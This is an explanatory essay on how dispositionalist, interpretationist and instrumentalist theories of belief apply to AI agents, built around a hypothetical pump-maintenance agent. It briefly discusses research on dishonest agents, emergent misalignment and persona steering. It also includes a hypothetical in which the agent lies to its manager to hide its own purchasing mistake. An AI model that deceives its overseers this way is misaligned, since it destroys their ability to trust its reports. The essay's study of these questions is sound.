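# Dispositionalist, interpretationist and instrumentalist accounts of belief, applied to artificial agents

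## The three accounts and the agent used as an example

In philosophy, a belief is the attitude someone has when they take something to be the case. This use is broader than the ordinary English one, in which "I believe that" often signals firm faith or some doubt. Anyone who glances at a desk and takes there to be a mug on it believes, in this sense, that there is one. Most everyday explanations of action rely on ordinary beliefs like this. In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) give the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is beer in it.

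Philosophers disagree about what has to be true of Sydney for her to have that belief. Most hold that something inside her must represent the beer in the fridge. Dispositionalists, interpretationists and instrumentalists start instead from what she does and would do. Philosophers developed these three accounts mainly for human beings, but the accounts now bear on the newer question of whether an artificial agent believes a given thing.

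### Propositions and standing beliefs

What Sydney believes is a *proposition*, which is what a declarative sentence expresses and can be true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Belief is one of several *propositional attitudes*, mental states that relate a subject to a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives their general form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. People can have different attitudes to the same proposition. One engineer may fear that a pump will fail, while a colleague doubts it and a competitor hopes for it.

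At any given moment, people aren't thinking about most of what they believe. Harry, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks plaid ties are hideous but seldom has the thought. His belief is *occurrent* when the thought is on his mind and *standing* the rest of the time. Similarly, a woman who runs a six-minute mile is still a six-minute miler while she is asleep. Many authors call standing beliefs "dispositional beliefs", which is confusing because people who reject dispositionalism accept standing beliefs too. If anything, a strict dispositionalist has more trouble with occurrent beliefs, because a thought that crosses Harry's mind is an event, and an event may manifest a disposition without being one.

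People also seem to believe things they have never considered. Nearly every adult would agree at once that 10,001 is greater than 10,000, but hardly anyone keeps a separate mental record of it. Philosophers call this *tacit* belief. A common suggestion is that people tacitly believe whatever they can quickly infer from their explicit beliefs, though the boundary is vague because quickness comes in degrees.

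### The maintenance agent and line 214

A *language agent* is a language model (a program trained to continue text) that runs in a loop with a memory, goals and tools for acting. The example used here is an agent that looks after the pumps in a factory. Its memory is a file of plain English sentences, one to a line. When a task arrives, a retrieval step searches the file for entries that seem relevant and gives the model only a few of them, along with the task. The model then produces text, some of which operates tools that order parts and send written reports to the staff.

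Line 214 of the file reads "The spare seals for pump 7 are the old size". Let P be the proposition that this sentence expresses. So far, nobody has asked about the seals, pump 7 has not needed new ones, and the retrieval step has never passed line 214 to the model. Does the agent believe P?

There are reasons for either answer, since the sentence is in the agent's own memory but has never made a difference to anything. A mechanic who noticed the size of the seals in March and has not thought of them since has an ordinary standing belief. Most people would say that a mechanic who has an unread note of the size in her coat pocket does not yet believe anything about the seals. The agent resembles both mechanics in some respects.

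### Representationalism and the belief box

According to *representationalism*, believing P requires an internal representation of P that plays the right role. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether language agents can have good or bad lives, quotes a 2011 estimate by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel that this is probably the majority view among philosophers of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a robot that stores a machine-language sentence that translates into English as "the chemical formula for water is H2O". When someone asks the robot which elements make up water, it fetches the sentence, combines it with others and produces an answer. Jerry Fodor, the best-known representationalist, held that humans think in much the same way, using sentences in an inborn "language of thought".

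Writers in this tradition say that the sentence is in the robot's "belief box". As Mandelbaum and Ballarini explain, the box is a metaphor that only marks the difference in role between believing a claim and merely supposing or imagining it. A believed sentence has to be ready for use in inference and in working out how to get what one wants. So being in the file is not enough to put line 214 in the belief box. The same file could contain "Pump 7 fails in January" as the premise of a safety drill, or a supplier's boast that the agent copied down to check later. A representationalist would look for a representation of P, in the file or in the model's trained weights, and ask whether it is ready for such use.

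Representationalists have a harder time explaining beliefs that don't seem to correspond to any sentence. Daniel Dennett and Fodor both discussed a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early, although no part of its code contains or readily implies the content "get the queen out early". Few would say that the program literally believes it should do so, but a person could show the same pattern in the same way. A representationalist who counts that pattern of behaviour alone as a belief has conceded most of what the rival accounts claim. Unlike the chess program, the maintenance agent has the sentence, but whether it has the pattern of behaviour is an open question.

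### Dispositionalism, interpretationism and instrumentalism

The appeal of starting from the pattern is easiest to see in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Nobody knows what is inside his head, but it still seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. Schwitzgebel calls views of this family "superficialist" and compares a belief to a personality trait such as extraversion, which need not be any single inner state.

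*Dispositionalism* is the view that believing P is having a suitable set of dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions, and it exists even when those conditions are absent. Salt in a dry jar, for example, is still soluble. The dispositions usually listed for belief include agreeing that P when asked, showing surprise if P turns out false, accepting Q on learning that P implies Q, and relying on P in one's plans. Narrow versions count only dispositions to behave and reason, while wide versions also count dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprise as well as showing it. A dispositionalist would look at what the agent would write, infer and order if the seals for pump 7 came up. Whether the line got into the file through a careful stock count or a typing error does not by itself matter, because the definition concerns only what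 the believer is disposed to do from now on.

On *interpretationism*, a system believes P if its behaviour is well explained by treating it as rational and as believing P. Its two main defenders are Dennett, who calls predicting a system in this way the *intentional stance*, and Donald Davidson, who began from the task of making sense of a stranger's unknown language. Suppose that Heddy boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on supplies. These acts form a pattern if she believes that a hurricane may be coming and has some obvious desires. For Dennett, having the belief is just fitting such a pattern. Interpretationists would look at the agent's behaviour as a whole and ask whether the best interpretation of it includes the belief that P.

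*Instrumentalism* is a view about the status of belief ascriptions more than a test for making them. Instrumentalists regard such ascriptions as useful tools. Hard instrumentalists deny that beliefs exist but still find it useful to talk about them. Soft instrumentalists think beliefs are real in a weaker sense, as the equator is. A country can truly be said to lie on the equator even though no line is marked on the ground. An instrumentalist would ask whether saying that the agent believes P helps the staff predict and manage it better. Soft instrumentalism fits naturally with either of the other two accounts, so a person can hold it alongside one of them.

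*AI Wellbeing* concludes that all viable versions of narrow dispositionalism and interpretationism predict that language agents have beliefs and desires. Even if that is right, it does not settle the case of line 214, because an agent can have many beliefs without having any about seals. Wide dispositionalists can also resist the general conclusion, since on their view an agent without conscious experience lacks some of the dispositions that belief requires.

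### Why the answer matters

Suppose a manager asks for a stock report and the agent writes that pump 7 has a full set of spare seals, ready to fit. If the agent believes P, and believes that the old size no longer fits, the report looks like a lie. If it does not, the report is a mistake, perhaps because the agent searched the file poorly.

Research on honesty in AI systems depends on this distinction. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest system as one that accurately reports its beliefs. In the paper's formal version, an honest agent gives only the answer that is most likely according to its model of the world. Honest answers can therefore be false. The paper's example is a football referee who overrules a correct call in good faith because he wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes.

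Their main theorem is that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is never wrong during training. An agent that says whatever its evaluators would judge to be true can give the same answers throughout training as an agent that says what it believes, and give different answers only in new situations. A narrow dispositionalist can accept this result, but has to say that the two agents differ in what they would do, or how they would reason, in those situations.

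Knowledge raises the same issue, because most epistemologists treat it as a kind of belief, traditionally as justified true belief. On that view, an investigator who writes that the agent "knew" the seals were the old size has already credited it with a belief. Friedl and colleagues say that intention and agency also rest on belief, but they concede that no theory of belief is generally accepted and that ascribing beliefs to machines is controversial.

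*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) sets out the sceptics' objection that a language model may answer inconsistently when the user or the prompt changes, so its outputs are poor evidence of a stable internal state that acts as a belief. Against this, it cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argued in 2025 that beliefs might well help a model predict text, which makes it largely an empirical question whether models have them. Both arguments concern internal states. For a dispositionalist or an interpretationist, inconsistent answers would count directly against the belief, whatever the model's internal states, because they would be gaps in the pattern of behaviour.

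### What engineers call a belief

Computer scientists have used the word "belief" for decades, although philosophers haven't agreed on what it means. The computer scientist Don Perlis wrote in 2000 that, for a programmer, a belief can be just a piece of data that has a truth value and that an agent can use in its reasoning. Ma and Valton (2023) quote him with approval in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*. By that definition, line 214 is already a belief, since it is true or false and the retrieval step can fetch it. The premise of the safety drill seems to meet the definition too, but a philosopher would not want to count it as a belief.

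In much of machine learning, a belief is a probability distribution. In a *belief network*, nodes stand for propositions or variables, arrows show direct dependencies between them, and conditional probabilities give the strength of each dependency. An agent built on such a network might have no sentence about the seals, only a probability of 0.9 for the old size and 0.1 for the new. Ma and Valton, a philosopher and a machine learning scientist, report in a note that they could not quite settle this. One pointed out that the field often takes beliefs to be distributions, and the other asked what the distributions are *about*, if not propositions. They suspect that their argument would lose little if they spoke of "belief-like states" instead.

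*The Many Uses of 'Belief' in AI* (Hadley, 1989) gives the fullest survey of the older usage. Hadley distinguished six uses and did not claim that the list was complete. The third column below applies each use to the maintenance agent, assuming that its file counts as what Hadley calls a belief base, the region of memory reserved for beliefs.

| Use of "belief" | What the agent believes | In the maintenance agent |
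|---|---|---|
| Stored sentences | Only the sentences in its belief base, word for word | Line 214 exactly as it stands |
| Contents | What the stored sentences express, however worded | P, in any wording |
| Information | The stored sentences and all their logical equivalents | Also "It is false that the spare seals for pump 7 are not the old size" |
| Derivability | Whatever follows by a logic that a computer can run in feasible time | Also "The spare seals for pump 7 are the old size or the roof leaks" |
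| Quick discovery | Whatever it could prove within a set time | Also "The spare seals do not fit", if another line gives the size that pump 7 now takes |
| Confidence | Propositions to a degree, as estimates of probability | P at 0.9, say |

Some of these uses are poor accounts of belief in the ordinary sense. The derivability use gives a finite machine infinitely many beliefs, and Hadley concluded that it describes what an agent could come to believe, not what it believes now. He objected to the confidence use because it is odd to say that someone believes a claim they rate as 15% likely. They believe that the claim *is* 15% likely, and an agent has to accept some judgement of this kind outright or keep assigning probabilities to its probabilities forever. Hadley attributed some of the variety among the six uses to the needs of particular applications and the rest to real disagreement about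 what belief is, a view he repeated in the 1991 journal version, *The many uses of ‘belief’ in AI*.

Stored sentences are an ingredient in nearly all of the six, which places the engineers' usage close to the belief box. This again raises the question of what makes one region of memory a *belief* base. Hadley saw that the definition threatened to be circular, and suggested that the agent is usually willing to act as though the sentences stored there are true, or at least to use them as premises when it plans. This introduces a disposition into the definition that seemed to need one least. He also required that the agent be able to interpret the sentence, a condition that most AI work of the time ignored because human users did the interpreting. A technician who opens the file understands line 214 at once, but the agent can understand it only through the language model, which has never been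 given the line.

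## Deciding which part of the system is the candidate believer

The maintenance agent consists of a file that holds line 214, a language model that could understand the line, and the software that connects them. Anyone asking whether "the agent" believes P first has to say which of these parts, or which combination, they mean. This question rarely comes up with people. A mechanic who says that the seals are the old size is also the one who will order new ones, so we attribute the belief to her as a whole.

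Deciding which processes and outputs of an AI system belong to the same mind is what philosophers call the *individuation problem*. A dispositionalist has to know whose dispositions to test, and an interpretationist has to know whose behaviour to interpret. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) points out that the problem arises even for someone who ascribes mental states only as a useful fiction, so instrumentalists face it too.

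### The candidates

Training sets a language model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word) from a text. Many computers can run the same weights at once, and each run on a particular conversation is an *instance*. During a run, the network produces *activations*, temporary patterns of numbers that depend on the text so far. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, suggest that questions about representation are primarily about the language model, while questions about dispositions to act are about the chatbot built on top of it. If so, accounts that start from behaviour should usually be applied to something larger than the weights.

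| Candidate | What it can do | How long it lasts | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing until a computer runs them, then produce text in any conversation | Until the last copy disappears | What the model learned in training, and nothing from any conversation |
| Instance | Read and write within one conversation | As long as the conversation stays with the same model | The conversation so far and the activations computed from it |
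| Conversation thread | The same, even if the provider switches models partway | As long as the conversation | The text of the conversation |
| Persona | Speak and act in a consistent character | A few replies, or the life of the model if the same character in different conversations counts as one | Traits and values, plus memories within a conversation |
| Whole agent with its memory file | Search the file, write reports, order parts | As long as the factory runs it | The file, and what the model learned in training |

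The hardware is a poor candidate, so the table omits it. A provider may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single processor often handles many people's conversations at once.

### Conversations as believers

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that the best candidate is the thread, a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation. He thinks this is what people are talking to when they use a chatbot, though he credits it only with "quasi-beliefs", which require no more than the right behaviour. He looks for something that really handles the inputs and outputs, lasts through the conversation, has coherent attitudes, has the attitudes it appears to have, and forms a single system.

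As Beckmann and Butlin report, Chalmers rejects the weights as the believer for three reasons. The weights specify a mathematical function, which could exist without any computer running it. They also stay the same during a conversation, while the thing people talk to takes in what it is told. And the same weights produce such different behaviour in different conversations that no single set of beliefs fits them. An instance avoids these problems, but providers sometimes switch models mid-conversation, for example to a slower one for a hard question, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.

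Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's definition of a thread, which is meant to handle this. A thread is a series of instances in which each is the successor of the one before. One instance is the successor of another if it receives the other's conversational history as context. Chalmers calls the successor relation "roughly a 'memory' relation", and it fits his sympathy for psychological views of personal identity, on which memories and other mental states make someone the same person over time, whatever happens to the body.

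Simon Goldstein starts from interpretationism and reaches nearly the same candidate. In a comment on pauldfr's Substack, he suggests that much talk of role play comes from a misguided attempt to ascribe one set of beliefs to a whole model. He would ascribe beliefs to individual agents, "roughly individuated by the conversation". He and Harvey Lederman propose looking for things whose behaviour one can predict well by ascribing coherent and fairly simple beliefs and desires to them, without dividing the system too finely.

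The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that no individual persists through the conversation, because only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin answer that an instance also stores results computed from earlier tokens and uses them at every later one. For example, when researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a pattern representing "rabbit" became active before the model had written any of the second line, and it shaped the words that led up to the rhyme. If the provider had switched models after the first two words of that line, the new model would have received those words without the plan, and might have ended the line on "habit".

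For this reason Beckmann and Butlin prefer the instance to the thread, and count a switch to a different model as a switch to a different mind. They say, however, that the argument assumes representationalism. A dispositionalist would care about the switch only if it changed what the system was disposed to do. A disposition to finish a half-written rhyme in a particular way may not survive the switch, but a belief that anyone could recover from the transcript probably would.

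Congdon considers switching at every token. Some models route each token through a different selection of their weights, and in principle one could alternate between two companies' models token by token. He expects the text would still be coherent, and concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist only at the scale of single tokens. Beckmann and Butlin note that routing within a model preserves the links to earlier tokens, which answers his first case but not his second. For an interpretationist, coherent text from two alternating models would be a reason to treat the pair as a single believer.

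### Roles and personas

Congdon also objects that a single prompt can reverse a model's apparent beliefs. If the user tells a helpful assistant to act as a villain, the attitudes reverse but the thread continues. The thread, which is Chalmers's candidate, therefore lasts through the conversation but is less coherent.

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. He and his colleagues later proposed that a chatbot plays roles, much as an actor does. An actor who announces on stage that the king is dead does not believe it. The comparison is less helpful for deciding whether anything behind the role has beliefs, since the actor has beliefs of her own and it is unclear whether the model does. Shanahan adds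 that attributing belief is especially delicate when an agent role-plays a distribution of characters at once, because then there is no single character to credit with a belief either.

To continue a story well, a language model has to track what the characters believe, including what they get wrong. In Anthropic's example, Linda asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. A model can track her mistaken belief without sharing it. It is hard to say when a model goes beyond tracking a character's beliefs and holds them itself. Dung and Thormann (2026) observe that the central idea of role play is that a model's outputs resemble the behaviour of certain characters. Resemblance alone does not settle much, because a mechanic who means what he says sounds like a mechanic, just as someone playing one does.

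Beckmann and Butlin think that some characters are stable enough to be candidate believers. They reserve the word "persona" for a stable set of dispositions that one can recognise again and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Their main evidence is research on *persona vectors*, directions in a model's activations that track its character. Researchers find such a direction by comparing a model's activations when it shows a trait with its activations when it suppresses the trait. Adding activation along that direction strengthens the trait, and subtracting activation weakens it. These directions also help explain *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it malicious on unrelated subjects. The training moves the model along an "evil" direction that was already there.

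Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles and compared their activations. In one model, whose activations have thousands of dimensions, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The most important ran from assistant-like roles, such as teacher and librarian, to ghosts and demons. In a conversation that coaxed another model into claiming to be conscious, the model's activations drifted steadily away from the assistant end. The model stopped making the claim when the researchers kept its activations near that end.

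Beckmann and Butlin then altered the activations that the model had stored from its own earlier replies in such a conversation, without changing the text. They asked "who are you?" ten times, and the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the altered one always called itself a "language model". They regard the experiment as preliminary, but it matters to a dispositionalist because two instances with the same weights and transcript had different dispositions. A transcript therefore does not always show which dispositions a candidate has.

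One of two ways to make a persona the believer is the *instance-persona view*, on which the believer is the stretch of a conversation in which one character is active. This makes the believer coherent, but when the character changes, a new believer starts with access to everything said and computed before. People who knew Phineas Gage, the railroad worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain, said that he was "no longer Gage", yet most accounts treat him as one person throughout.

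On the *model-persona view*, all the conversations in which a model presents the same character belong to one mind. No information passes between those conversations, so two users could give the character conflicting news and leave the same mind believing both P and not-P. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times, except that the mind's beliefs differ between branches rather than between times. The view also depends on personas having natural boundaries, for which the evidence is still partial.

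### Whether role-playing models believe what they say

A model playing Aristotle will deny that the Earth orbits the Sun. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether such denials reflect what the model believes. They used ten historical figures and five generic characters from past eras. For each, they prepared 120 *era-believed* statements, which are false but which the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. They compared these with 120 *era-false* statements on the same topics, which are also false but which the character would have rejected. Because both sets are false, if a probe tracked only present-day truth, there would be no reason to expect playing the character to affect its scores for the two sets differently.

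A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on 800 true and 800 false statements and scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. To test behaviour, they presented an era-believed claim as the model's own statement, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and counted how often the model stood by it. In a separate test, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

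They created the characters by several methods, ranging from prompting to *Open Character Training*, which trains a model on a written account of the character's outlook and on self-descriptions in the character's voice. They also included emergently misaligned models for comparison. These were the main results for Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by false claims | Reasoned from them |
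|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns different falsehoods from the other rows. Its probe score is for claims such as denials of historical atrocities, and its other two figures cover a wider set of falsehoods. Probe scores for the smaller Qwen 3 8B followed the same order, rising by 0.04, 0.09 and 0.15.

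After training on 300 answers, the models gave their identity in character 98.4% of the time, so the weak result in the first row does not come from a failure to play the role. They often withdrew a claim while staying in character. The rate at which they stood by a claim was 64.9% for truths that the era accepted and only 0.5% for era-false statements. Role play therefore had some effect, which also appeared in the probe results. Every method affected era-believed statements differently from era-false ones, in the direction expected for the character.

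A narrow dispositionalist can judge belief from the behavioural columns without the probes. A Darwin character who gives up the aether at the first challenge, and mostly fails to reason from it, lacks many of the dispositions that make up belief in it. Open Character Training is a more awkward case because the character has most of the tested dispositions, but the probe score has risen only a little. A dispositionalist may therefore credit the character with beliefs that a representationalist would still doubt.

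There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the probes. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is, and that they use "belief" only as a convenient shorthand. The main test also placed each statement in the user's turn. Another small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests that a model's persona is not active while it reads the user's words, so the test may have missed the persona's effect. Placing the statements in the model's own turn gave similar results, which partly addresses this worry. But Beckmann and Butlin also cite work by Lampinen and colleagues in which a single direction marked claims as true or false, and the claims it marked as true changed with the persona. A probe's score may therefore reflect what the current persona treats as true rather than a view the model holds under every persona.

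The results also provide little evidence about the helpful assistant, the persona that the maintenance agent presents. Beckmann and Butlin take them to show that a role such as Darwin is shallower than a persona. For example, an assistant that plays the villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model pushed deeply into the character does not. The Darwin case therefore doesn't show that an assistant's ordinary answers are only a performance.

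### Two sessions that disagree about pump 7

Suppose a technician asks two sessions of the same model about the spare seals for pump 7. The first session runs as the maintenance agent. This time the retrieval step finds line 214 of the file, and the model answers that the seals are the old size. The second session runs on an office computer without the file. It answers that the seals are the current size, because suppliers normally ship that size.

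If the weights are the candidate, they seem to believe both P and not-P. It is more sensible to say they have no belief about the seals. The two sessions share a disposition to answer as the context suggests, but that is not a belief about pump 7.

If each instance is a candidate, the first believes P and the second believes not-P, assuming that each would also reason and act on its answer. They disagree as two mechanics might, and neither is inconsistent. The same is true if each thread is a candidate, since neither session received the other's history. If the model were switched partway through the first session, Chalmers would count one believer in that session and Beckmann and Butlin would count two, though both might believe P.

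Both sessions present the same helpful assistant. On the instance-persona view, each session still has its own believer. On the model-persona view, one mind believes P in one session and not-P in the other, so the contradiction remains, although the different information in each session explains it.

If the candidate is the whole agent with its memory file, only the first session belongs to it. The agent gave one answer, and what happened on the office computer is no evidence about its beliefs. A session tomorrow would also belong to it if that session used the same file. Read literally, Chalmers's definition would make that session a new thread, because it would not receive today's conversation. A supporter could widen the successor relation to include memory files, and then the thread and the whole agent would be nearly the same thing.

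Some contradictions are harder to remove. Suppose two sessions both have the file, but the retrieval step finds line 214 when someone writes "seals" and misses it when someone writes "gaskets". The maintenance agent then gives opposite answers in the two sessions, which is a real gap in its pattern of behaviour. One could still remove the contradiction by treating each session as a separate believer, but a tester who is free to do this after seeing the answers can make almost any system look consistent.

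### Fixing the candidate before the test

A workable rule is to choose the smallest candidate that produces all the behaviour to be explained, and to do so before asking any questions. The tester writes down the candidate's parts and which changes would leave it the same candidate, and then counts only its answers. For one chat with a customer, the thread may be enough. The stock report and the orders for pump 7 depend on a file that outlasts any conversation, so there the candidate is the whole agent: a particular version of the model, its standing instructions, the file, the retrieval step and the tools. Adding a line to the file can count as the agent learning something, but an agent with a new model is best treated as a new candidate until someone has repeated the tests.

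Treating the whole agent as the candidate believer makes results harder to generalize. Evidence that the maintenance agent believes P gives little reason to think that the same model believes P on the office computer, and researchers may have to repeat the tests after an update to the retrieval step. Larger candidates also have more opportunities to be inconsistent, so the whole agent may have fewer beliefs than its separate sessions do. The choice also favors some philosophical views over others, because it counts the memory file as part of the believer, whereas few people would count the unread note in the mechanic's coat pocket as part of the mechanic.

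## Writing down the dispositions that would make up the belief

Once the tester has chosen the whole maintenance agent as the candidate believer, a dispositionalist has to say which dispositions would make up the belief that P. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) states each disposition as a conditional: if condition C holds, the agent will, or probably will, go into state S. A conditional about seals can be true of an agent that nobody has asked about seals, just as salt is soluble even when it is dry.

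### From Braithwaite to Stalnaker

R. B. Braithwaite gave one of the first definitions of this kind in the early 1930s. On his view, someone believes P if they entertain P (have it before their mind) and are disposed to act as if P were true. The first condition brings this close to an account of occurrent belief, and a sleeping mechanic would not meet it. Only the second condition became standard.

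In 1949, Gilbert Ryle preferred an open-ended list. Someone who believes that the ice is thin will say so, object when others deny it, and draw conclusions from it. They will also be prone "to skate warily, to shudder, to dwell in imagination on possible disasters". Imagining a disaster is not outward behaviour, although philosophers usually read Ryle as a behaviourist who wanted to replace talk about minds with talk about behaviour. Schwitzgebel claims him, "a bit optimistically" by his own admission, as the first dispositionalist to count conscious experience as well as behaviour.

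Two later definitions, both of which *AI Wellbeing* quotes as examples of narrow dispositionalism, replace the list with a general formula. For Ruth Barcan Marcus (1990), a person believes P just in case, given their desires and needs and the circumstances around them, they are disposed to act as if P obtained. Robert Stalnaker (1984) defined belief and desire as a pair:

- Believing P means having a tendency to do what would usually get one what one wants, if P and the rest of one's beliefs were true.
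- Desiring P means having a tendency to do what would usually make P true, if one's beliefs were true.

We can check Ryle's list one item at a time, but we can't derive any actions from Stalnaker's formula until we specify the agent's desires and other beliefs.

### A list for line 214

Here is a first attempt at a list for P, in Ryle's manner. The third column gives what each entry takes for granted.

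| If this happens | the agent would | assuming that it |
|---|---|---|
| A technician asks what size the spare seals are | Answer that they are the old size | Wants to inform the technician |
| The seals in pump 7 wear out | Order the new size | Wants the pump to run, and believes that it now takes the new size |
| It learns that pump 7 takes only the new size | Conclude that the spares will not fit | Has some reason to think about the spares |
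| A technician sends a photograph of a spare with the new size stamped on it | Treat this as unexpected, correct line 214 and check related entries | Trusts the photograph |

The third entry is a *cognitive* disposition, a tendency to move from one mental state to another, and the others are behavioural. The last entry is a substitute for looking surprised, because an agent that writes reports has no face. A wide dispositionalist would add that the agent should *feel* surprised.

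### Chisholm's objection

The third column is the weak point of the list. In 1957 Roderick Chisholm objected that a belief on its own does not dispose anyone to do anything in particular. Schwitzgebel illustrates this with Geronimo, who believes his aunt's train arrives in twenty-five minutes. The belief disposes him to go to the station only if he wants to meet her and has roughly the right idea of how to get there.

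The maintenance agent shows the same thing when we hold its beliefs constant and vary its goal. It believes that the spares are the old size, that pump 7 takes the new size, that the seals now in the pump will last about a month, and that a sister factory still uses the old size.

Suppose first that the agent wants to keep pump 7 running. The spares won't help when the present seals fail, so it orders the new size. If it instead wants to recover money from unused stock, it offers to sell the spares to the sister factory, the only place where they are worth something, and orders nothing. Finally, suppose the agent bought the spares itself and wants to hide the mistake from the manager. It places no order that might draw attention, and when a technician asks about the spares, it says they are the new size.

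All three agents have the same belief, but only the first orders seals. The third lacks even the listed disposition about answering questions, and it lacks it because it believes P. If it didn't believe P, its answer would be an honest mistake rather than a lie. Different beliefs can also lead to the same behaviour. An agent that thought someone had stolen the spares would order the new size too.

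One could repair the list by moving the third column into the conditions: if the seals wear out, *and the agent wants the pump to run, and believes that it takes the new size*, then it orders the new size. This makes each entry more accurate, but the list now explains one belief by mentioning another belief and a desire, and the early dispositionalists mostly hoped to explain belief in terms of something less puzzling. Defining the desire by what the agent would do requires mentioning its beliefs again.

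### Defining belief and desire together

David Lewis showed in 1972 how to avoid the circle, using a device from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The trick is to define all the mental terms at once. Start with a small theory of the agent, leaving out most of its beliefs for brevity:

1. Receiving a stock count that gives the old size usually causes the agent to believe P.
2. Receiving an instruction to keep pump 7 running usually causes it to want pump 7 to run.
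3. Receiving an instruction to clear unused stock usually causes it to want to clear unused stock.
4. If it believes P and wants pump 7 to run, it orders the new size when the seals wear out.
5. If it believes P and wants to clear unused stock, it offers the spares to the sister factory.

Now replace "believe P" with *x*, the first want with *y* and the second with *z*. The result is a *Ramsey sentence*: there are states *x*, *y* and *z* such that a stock count usually causes *x*, an agent in *x* and *y* orders the new size, an agent in *x* and *z* offers the spares for sale, and so on. It contains no mental words. If T(*x*, *y*, *z*) stands for the five clauses together, the definition of belief is:

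The agent believes P if and only if ∃*x* ∃*y* ∃*z* (T(*x*, *y*, *z*) and the agent is in *x*).

The belief is whatever state combines with one desire to produce an order and with another to produce a sale. The variation in behaviour that Chisholm pointed out, which made the list of dispositions fail, now helps to identify the belief. A serious version of this definition would need clauses for all of the agent's beliefs and desires.

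According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers did not discuss this reply widely until classical dispositionalism had largely gone out of fashion. The reply also takes a dispositionalist part of the way towards *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is defined by its typical causes and effects, because the first three clauses concern what causes the states, while a strict dispositionalist counts only what the states lead to. Without those clauses, it is harder to tell beliefs from desires, because an order for new seals might come from wanting the pump to run or from wanting a full stockroom.

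Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, argues that behaviourists can also use Ramsey sentences, provided they let the variables stand for the causal bases of dispositions, meaning whatever in the agent produces the behaviour. A dispositionalist who accepts this concedes that the inside of the agent is relevant, but still need not say what the internal states are made of.

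### Stereotypes and excuses

The other reply is to give up the reduction and leave the mental words in the list, as Schwitzgebel does. He asks when we can say that a particular person believes a particular thing, and he sees no harm in mentioning the person's other beliefs and desires in the answer. Mentioning them would be circular only if the aim were to eliminate talk of belief altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view *liberal dispositionalism* and notes that it does little to show that minds are wholly physical, which was a large part of the original appeal of dispositionalist theories.

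Liberal dispositionalism is easier to apply to people than to machines. Nobody doubts that Sydney wants things, so we can say that she would go to the fridge if she wanted a beer. With the maintenance agent, people disagree partly about whether it wants anything. A tester can take a goal from the agent's instructions, such as keeping the pumps running, and see whether its behaviour serves that goal. But this is evidence for a belief and a desire together, so someone who doubts that the agent has one can also doubt that it has the other.

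Schwitzgebel characterizes a belief by its *dispositional stereotype*, the cluster of dispositions that people associate with it, rather than by a strict definition. A stereotypical tiger has stripes and four legs, but a white tiger with three legs is still a tiger. Likewise, no single disposition is necessary or sufficient for believing P. The more of the stereotype someone fits, and the more central the parts they fit, the more accurate it is to say that they believe P. How close the fit must be depends on why one is asking. In a blog post, *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he allows that scientists might construct the profile of dispositions instead of taking it from everyday psychology, which could be useful for agents that differ systematically from people.

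The dispositions hold only if other things are equal. Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, but he is stingy and tells his guests there is none. Schwitzgebel counts this as an *excused* deviation, which takes nothing away from the belief. Suppose the company withdraws the maintenance agent's permission to place orders. When the seals wear out, the agent orders nothing, but it writes to the manager that new ones are needed, and it would order them if it could. The disposition to order is masked, and a fair tester would not count the missing order against the belief. A failure to order would count if the agent had permission, had line 214 in front of it and knew which size the pump takes, but still fitted the spares into its repair plan.

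Schwitzgebel gives no firm rule for separating the two kinds of failure, and doubts one exists. As a rough guide, a failure is excused when it occurs only in special circumstances and the rest of the pattern remains. Someone keen to defend an agent could excuse every wrong answer this way, so a tester would do well to decide in advance which excuses to accept.

### In-between belief

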